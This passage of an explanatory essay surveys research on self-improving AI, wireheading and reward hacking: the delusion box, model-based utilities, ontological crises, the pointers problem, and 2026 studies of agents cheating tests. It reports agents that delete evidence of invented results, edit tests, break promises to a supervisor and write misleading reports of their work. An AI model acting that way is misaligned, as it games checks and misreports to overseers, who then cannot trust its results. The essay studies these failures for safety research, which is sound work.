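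The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it. But hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on a record that the agents could edit. The crack program exploits the same weakness when it relabels fine cracks as scratches. Whether a system would protect its evidence depends on its goals, but a designer can at least keep the measuring equipment outside the code that the system may rewrite.

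### Later self-modifying agents

An agent with a high benchmark score isn't necessarily good at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures the productivity of a *clade*, meaning an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 40% but its descendants never exceed 45%, while another scores 30% but has descendants that reach 60%. The second is the better ancestor despite its lower score.

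The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the program that manages the archive and chooses parents. By contrast, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to make modifications. This could help them find better ways to improve, but it leaves a designer with fewer fixed parts to rely on when checking the results.

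### Real measurements, selected by the system

A system can draw the wrong conclusion from genuine measurements. Epoch AI showed this when it tested whether AI agents could make a research discovery without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the gains from their methods with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

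On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and after similar amounts of time the figure was only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or were based on existing work.

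Reporting only the best run can make a useless method look effective. If the method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Each score is a real measurement that does not depend on the agent's opinion, but the agent decides which one to report. The factory's crack program went wrong in the same way when the supplier sent only sound parts to the rig.

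One way to keep a lucky run from determining the result is to fix the number of runs in advance and average them all. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* ran each solution 200 times in a test of how quickly AI-written programs could train an image classifier. Averaging 200 runs takes more computing time than a single run, but it makes the random error about 14 times smaller.

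Some newer models had probably learned about SDPO during training, but they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its write-up did not mention the method. Owen and Bye conclude that having research ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Their test covers only one discovery, and they add that models are improving exceptionally fast.

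Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the "real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification".

### How far can thought replace experiment?

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems must increasingly learn from the results of their own actions. They point out that a system that learned only to reason like people would inherit those people's mistakes. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might explain nature in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each set of ideas by running experiments and revising their theories to fit the results.

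"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses "experience" to include interaction that isn't physical. One of its examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But for questions about the physical world, a system needs to act in it or at least observe it.

If experiments are necessary, they may limit the pace of progress. Suppose a research project takes ten days, eight spent thinking and programming and two spent waiting for an experiment to finish. An AI that did the thinking and programming 100 times faster would complete the project in 2.08 days, only 4.8 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

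OpenAI accepts that something like this could happen in AI research, and names computing power and tasks that are hard to automate as possible constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But the number of experiments a researcher can run is not fixed. The average among researchers who ran experiments reached a record in August 2026, as OpenAI used more AI coding agents and had more computing power.

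In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that thought can extract a lot from little data. A simulated civilisation much more intelligent than ours receives a message from the universe that runs the simulation. New pieces arrive very slowly compared with the speed of its thought, but its scientists learn a great deal about the world outside by studying each piece at length. Yudkowsky suggests that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

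He is right that people extract only a small part of the information in their observations. Three video frames contain far more data than anyone needs to write down a simple law of motion. But most of that data may be irrelevant to the question. In the Earth's weak gravity, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, far too small for a webcam to detect. The reasoner could think of both theories, but it would need another observation to tell which was right.

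Thought can still greatly reduce the number of experiments a program needs. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for the factory's cracks. A program that tested them one at a time would need about 500 experiments on average. If it could design experiments that each ruled out half the remaining explanations, it would need ten. If each experiment had only two possible results, more thought could not reduce the number further, because fewer than ten yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

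Recent evidence on the pace of discovery doesn't clearly favour either side. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found a clear acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but not in the records for seven optimization problems. Slow trials might explain the lack of acceleration in the several problems that require training runs or large numbers of games, but not in the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication, which is a purely mathematical problem.

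By November, METR had estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. This counts against the view that experiments already set a firm limit on AI research. But AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, so they can run more at once by adding processors. Engineers who need to know how a new alloy behaves after a year of use may have to wait a year, unless they already know enough about the metal to trust a faster test.

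## Would the system keep its evidence and its goals tied to the world?

An outside check corrects a system only if the system leaves the result intact and acts on it. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that would have exposed its invented test results. Whether a more capable system would do the same depends on its goal. A system that wants a high reading has a reason to tamper with the instrument, while one that wants to change something in the world has a reason to keep the instrument accurate. But designers have to define a goal about the world using some model of it, and a self-improving system may replace that model.

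### A device for editing observations

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, that sits between the world and an agent's senses. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also gives the box a program, which can pass the world's signal through unchanged or replace it with anything the agent likes. The box represents any real way for an agent to alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward. Ring and Orseau asked which of four learning agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box.

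Suppose a furnace has a faulty damper that is either open or shut. It stays in one position for four batches, and then a coin toss decides its position for the next four. Before each batch, a program chooses a heat setting to suit one position or the other. After the batch, a sensor shows where the damper was. The program has a 50% chance of choosing the right setting for the first batch of every four. It can then use the first sensor reading to choose correctly for the other three, so its setting is right $(0.5 + 3)/4 = 0.875$ of the time on average.

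| Agent | What it maximises | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward per batch | 0.875 | 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 for reaching the goal, halved for each step it takes | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| Prediction-seeking | Share of observations it predicts correctly | 0.875 | 1 |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total probability of the hypotheses it has not ruled out | −1/8 | −1 |

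The reward-seeking agent gets 1 whenever the sensor reading matches its heat setting. With the box, it can make every reading match.

The goal-seeking agent's goal is for the control panel to report that the damper is working. Repairing the damper takes six steps, while faking the report takes two. The agent would have no reason to prefer the box if the repair were just as quick.

The prediction-seeking agent scores by correctly predicting its next observation, so it can succeed by having the box show "open" every time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains more generally that the box's output is more predictable than the world's.

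The knowledge-seeking agent starts with eight equally likely explanations of the fault. Three experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations leave one, which had a probability of 1/8 at the start. Using the box rules out none, because it shows only what the agent set it to show, which fits all eight equally well.

These figures assume that the agent is sure the box works. If it gives the box a probability $P$ and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without it, then using the box is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The reward-seeking agent therefore uses the box once

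$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For the damper, the threshold is 0.889. At $P = 0.95$, using the box is worth at least 0.95, compared with at most 0.88 for honest work. The goal-seeking agent's threshold is only 1/16, because faking the report is so much faster.

Ring and Orseau call most of these results "arguments" because they are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists. Their argument about knowledge-seeking covers an ideal agent that knows the true environment, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They also claim only that a knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box *consistently*, so it might still try the box to find out what it does.

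Their suggestion that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI is hard to accept, because such an agent never puts its knowledge to use (see the discussion of AIXI). In a world with real randomness, it could also keep raising its score by watching coin tosses, since each toss rules out half of the hypotheses that specify the whole sequence.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Once a reward-seeking agent controls its own reward, all it can still lose is the code that keeps the box running. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It would still seek accurate information about anything that threatened it. A system can therefore keep a good model of the world after its work has stopped depending on that model. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents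 are worse off because they must overwrite the observations that would warn them of danger.

### Goals about the world instead of the readings

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed changing what the agent values from its observations to the state of the world that it infers. For example, he cares whether his dogs are happy, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen although he cannot see or hear them. Watching a film would change what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

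The agent first learns a model $q$ from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then works out how probable each hidden course of events $z$ is, and averages the utility over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The damper example follows one of Hibbard's own. Suppose the program now scores 1 when its heat setting matches the damper's real position, as inferred by its model. In that model, an overwritten reading shows only what the program wrote. After overwriting the sensor, the program would have to guess the position every time.

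| What the utility depends on | Program reads the sensor | Program overwrites the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The damper's inferred position | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The program now has a reason to protect its sensor, because better information leads to better settings. Hibbard shows this in two examples but does not prove it for agents in general. But he also points out that if the damper followed a fixed schedule that the program had already learned, the program could match it perfectly without the sensor, and would gain nothing from keeping the sensor accurate.

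The remedy also depends on the model being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes this with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. In the furnace, a program whose model treated overwritten readings as genuine would infer that the damper always matched its setting and give itself a score of 1, just as if it had set out to deceive itself.

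Another difficulty is that designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. They can only describe what the function should refer to, such as "John Smith's health", and leave the agent to find the matching part of the model. Hibbard acknowledges that the description may match nothing in the model, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this.

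### Learning the goal from rewards

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) looked for a way to avoid writing the utility function by hand. "Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward, and is named after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. In *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats each reward as evidence about the unknown true utility function of the person or judge who gives it.

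This alone does not help, because an agent can tamper with evidence too. Suppose a chess program is choosing between a neutral position and a lost one, and considers two utility functions:

| Possible utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program could lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. Only the second function gives a lost position a reward of 1, so the program would conclude that losing is good and value its defeat at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as a reward-seeking agent does.

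The restriction lets the agent take an action only if two predictions agree in every state that could result: the probability that the sensor will show a given reward, and the probability that the true utility function would give that reward, according to the agent's present beliefs about the function. Losing and setting the sensor to 1 fails this test, because the sensor is certain to show 1 while the true function has only a 1/3 chance of giving it. Losing without tampering with the sensor passes, but its expected value is $\tfrac23(-1) + \tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so the program prefers the neutral position.

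For any permitted action $a$, the value simplifies to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$, and $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. The sensor reading has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. It can still learn from the reward it actually receives.

The result assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is working, that the agent has at least one permitted action, and that it does not disable its sensor by accident. The first assumption is the most demanding. Everitt and Hutter suggest meeting it by calibrating the agent in a few states where its designers know that the sensor works, so the method needs some outside assurance about the sensor at the start. They tried this in a simulation with five situations and four sensor conditions. A reward-seeking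 agent always chose the condition that displayed the maximum reward. The restricted agent, calibrated on two states, could usually choose only states with a working sensor.

Everitt and Hutter's proof covers an agent that takes a single action, and they leave longer sequences for later work. They also identify a kind of utility function that rewards can never rule out. For example, the candidate "the sensor shows a high reward" fits every reading, whether or not the agent has tampered with the sensor. They explore limiting the candidates to functions that ignore, or nearly ignore, the sensor's state. To do this, the designers would have to know which parts of the agent's model represent the sensor.

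### What happens to a goal when the model changes?

Hibbard proves that, under some assumptions, an agent will not replace its utility function, which agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion about the Gödel machine. But an agent can keep the wording of a goal and still lose track of what the goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

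In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The new model is more accurate, but the agent can no longer tell which of the model's states satisfy the goal.

The crack program could face the same problem. Suppose its goal is to produce as few cracked parts as possible, and its model sorts parts into "cracked" and "sound". It then learns from better metallurgy that every part contains flaws, from microscopic to plainly visible. If every flaw counts as a crack, no part can be acceptable. If a flaw counts only when it shows up on the factory's camera, the program could meet its goal with parts that break in service.

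An agent like AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal depends only on its observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. But such a goal makes the agent vulnerable to the delusion box again. De Blanc also rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let $\phi$ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. A second map, $\phi^{-1}$, goes from old states to new ones, but need not be an exact inverse of $\phi$.

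To find good maps, de Blanc requires each model to be able to imitate the other. Let $T^x$ give the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and let $A$ give the probability of each observation in each state, with subscripts 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The maps should satisfy

$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi$$

In the formula for $T_1^x$, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of the action there, and translates the result back. The result should nearly match a prediction made directly in the new model. The formula for $A_1$ requires both models to predict similar observations. De Blanc adds the same conditions in the opposite direction and has a computer search for the maps with the smallest total mismatch.

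He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that the corridor has five. The table shows the best map from ten searches. Its last column applies the same map to a different goal.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
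|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still aims for the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect, though De Blanc admits that someone could conceivably argue for the fourth cell instead. Old cell 3 is less clear. The map sends the agent to new cell 4, next to the right-hand end, but if the designers chose cell 3 because it was two steps from the left-hand end, they would want new cell 3. The two models do not contain the designers' reasons, so comparing them cannot show which cell the designers would want.

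De Blanc presents his method as a starting point. It works only for models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. The search also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so the agent's goal might depend on which one the search reaches.

### The pointers problem

Translation is harder when the goal comes from someone else's model. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people care about things they infer and may never observe. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one of them a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures do not show it. The person ranks the worlds about equally, though they would prefer the one without the genocide if they knew about it.

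An AI that learned only from such rankings would pursue people's *estimates* of how good a world is. *the pointers problem distilled* describes the likely result as a world where suffering counts as acceptable as long as nobody can see it. Hibbard's remedy does not prevent this, because the AI could have an accurate model and untouched sensors and still aim at the wrong part of the model. Its designers need a way to point from something in a person's model, such as another person's happiness, to the corresponding thing in the AI's model, if there is one.

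Some researchers reply that a capable AI will know what people mean by ordinary words, so the designers can name what they want in English. This may well solve the problem of finding the right concept, but an AI can know what people mean without aiming at it. Suppose an AI learns to maximise how often someone presses an approval button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI could understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with a dangerous side effect that nobody will notice until after the button is pressed. One critic of Wentworth therefore prefers to separate finding the concept from motivating the AI to pursue it.

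Another reply is that the AI should adopt people's beliefs along with their values. If an AI became convinced that the Moon was made of cheese, its plans could look terrible to the people it served even if it had their values right. Using their beliefs would keep its plans sensible from their point of view. But many human beliefs are false, so defenders refer instead to the beliefs people would endorse after reflection. That seems a better standard, but someone still has to work out what those beliefs are.

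Some goals refer to things that don't exist, so an accurate model of the world contains nothing that matches them. For example, a person may want to please the ghosts of her ancestors. If she learned that ghosts don't exist, she would still have most of her other goals, such as protecting her family. Wentworth thinks a general method of translation could report an error in such cases, which would be much safer than silently picking the nearest match. He expects these errors to be fairly rare in practice, but only if he is right that different minds tend to form the same natural concepts.

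### Do current models aim at the grader?

Developers train many language models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do what its developers intended or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both produce the same results, so the scores can't show which one the model has learned. Similarly, no reward could rule out Everitt and Hutter's "high reading" utility function.

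In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, much as Slocum and colleagues did to implant false beliefs. One copy read that the grader favoured a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite, and the other read the reverse. If a model follows the grader, its two copies will write in different styles. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so the model had little other reason to prefer one.

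The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. Their preferences among those three changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues then tested a more important choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described one party, either the grader or the leadership, as valuing honesty and the other as valuing a finished task.

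| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the notable change is the fall to 9%. It usually behaved honestly when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said that leadership wanted the task finished.

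The method also detected models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

This is good evidence for one premise of Ring and Orseau's argument, that training by reward can make a system follow the source of the reward when that source conflicts with what its developers want. It doesn't show that o3 would use a delusion box, because following a grader's supposed preferences is different from taking control of the grader. A model could also follow those preferences as a means to some other end. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The measurement also has a pointers problem, since it works only if "the grader"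 in the documents matches something in the model's picture of its situation.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A system made of many agents can also stray from its task when the agents learn from one another's work. In November, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that demanded a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

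Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, in which an automatic check marked code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

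Rejected cheats still influenced other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. According to Vaid, an "accepted" label seems to act as permission, since agents copied the same code more often when it had the label, but even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that works.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of this difference may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, so networks working on them would have both more cheats and more cheating neighbours. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate test within a single conversation, 70% of agents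 that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%.

These experiments provide less evidence about what an agent ultimately wants than Højmark and colleagues' do, because the models' weights stayed fixed and an agent that copied an accepted cheat may have been following what it took to be the team's rules. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

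These findings bear more directly on self-improving systems that keep an archive of successful work for later versions to build on. If a check wrongly accepts one cheat, that cheat can become an example for other versions. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the others before then. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.
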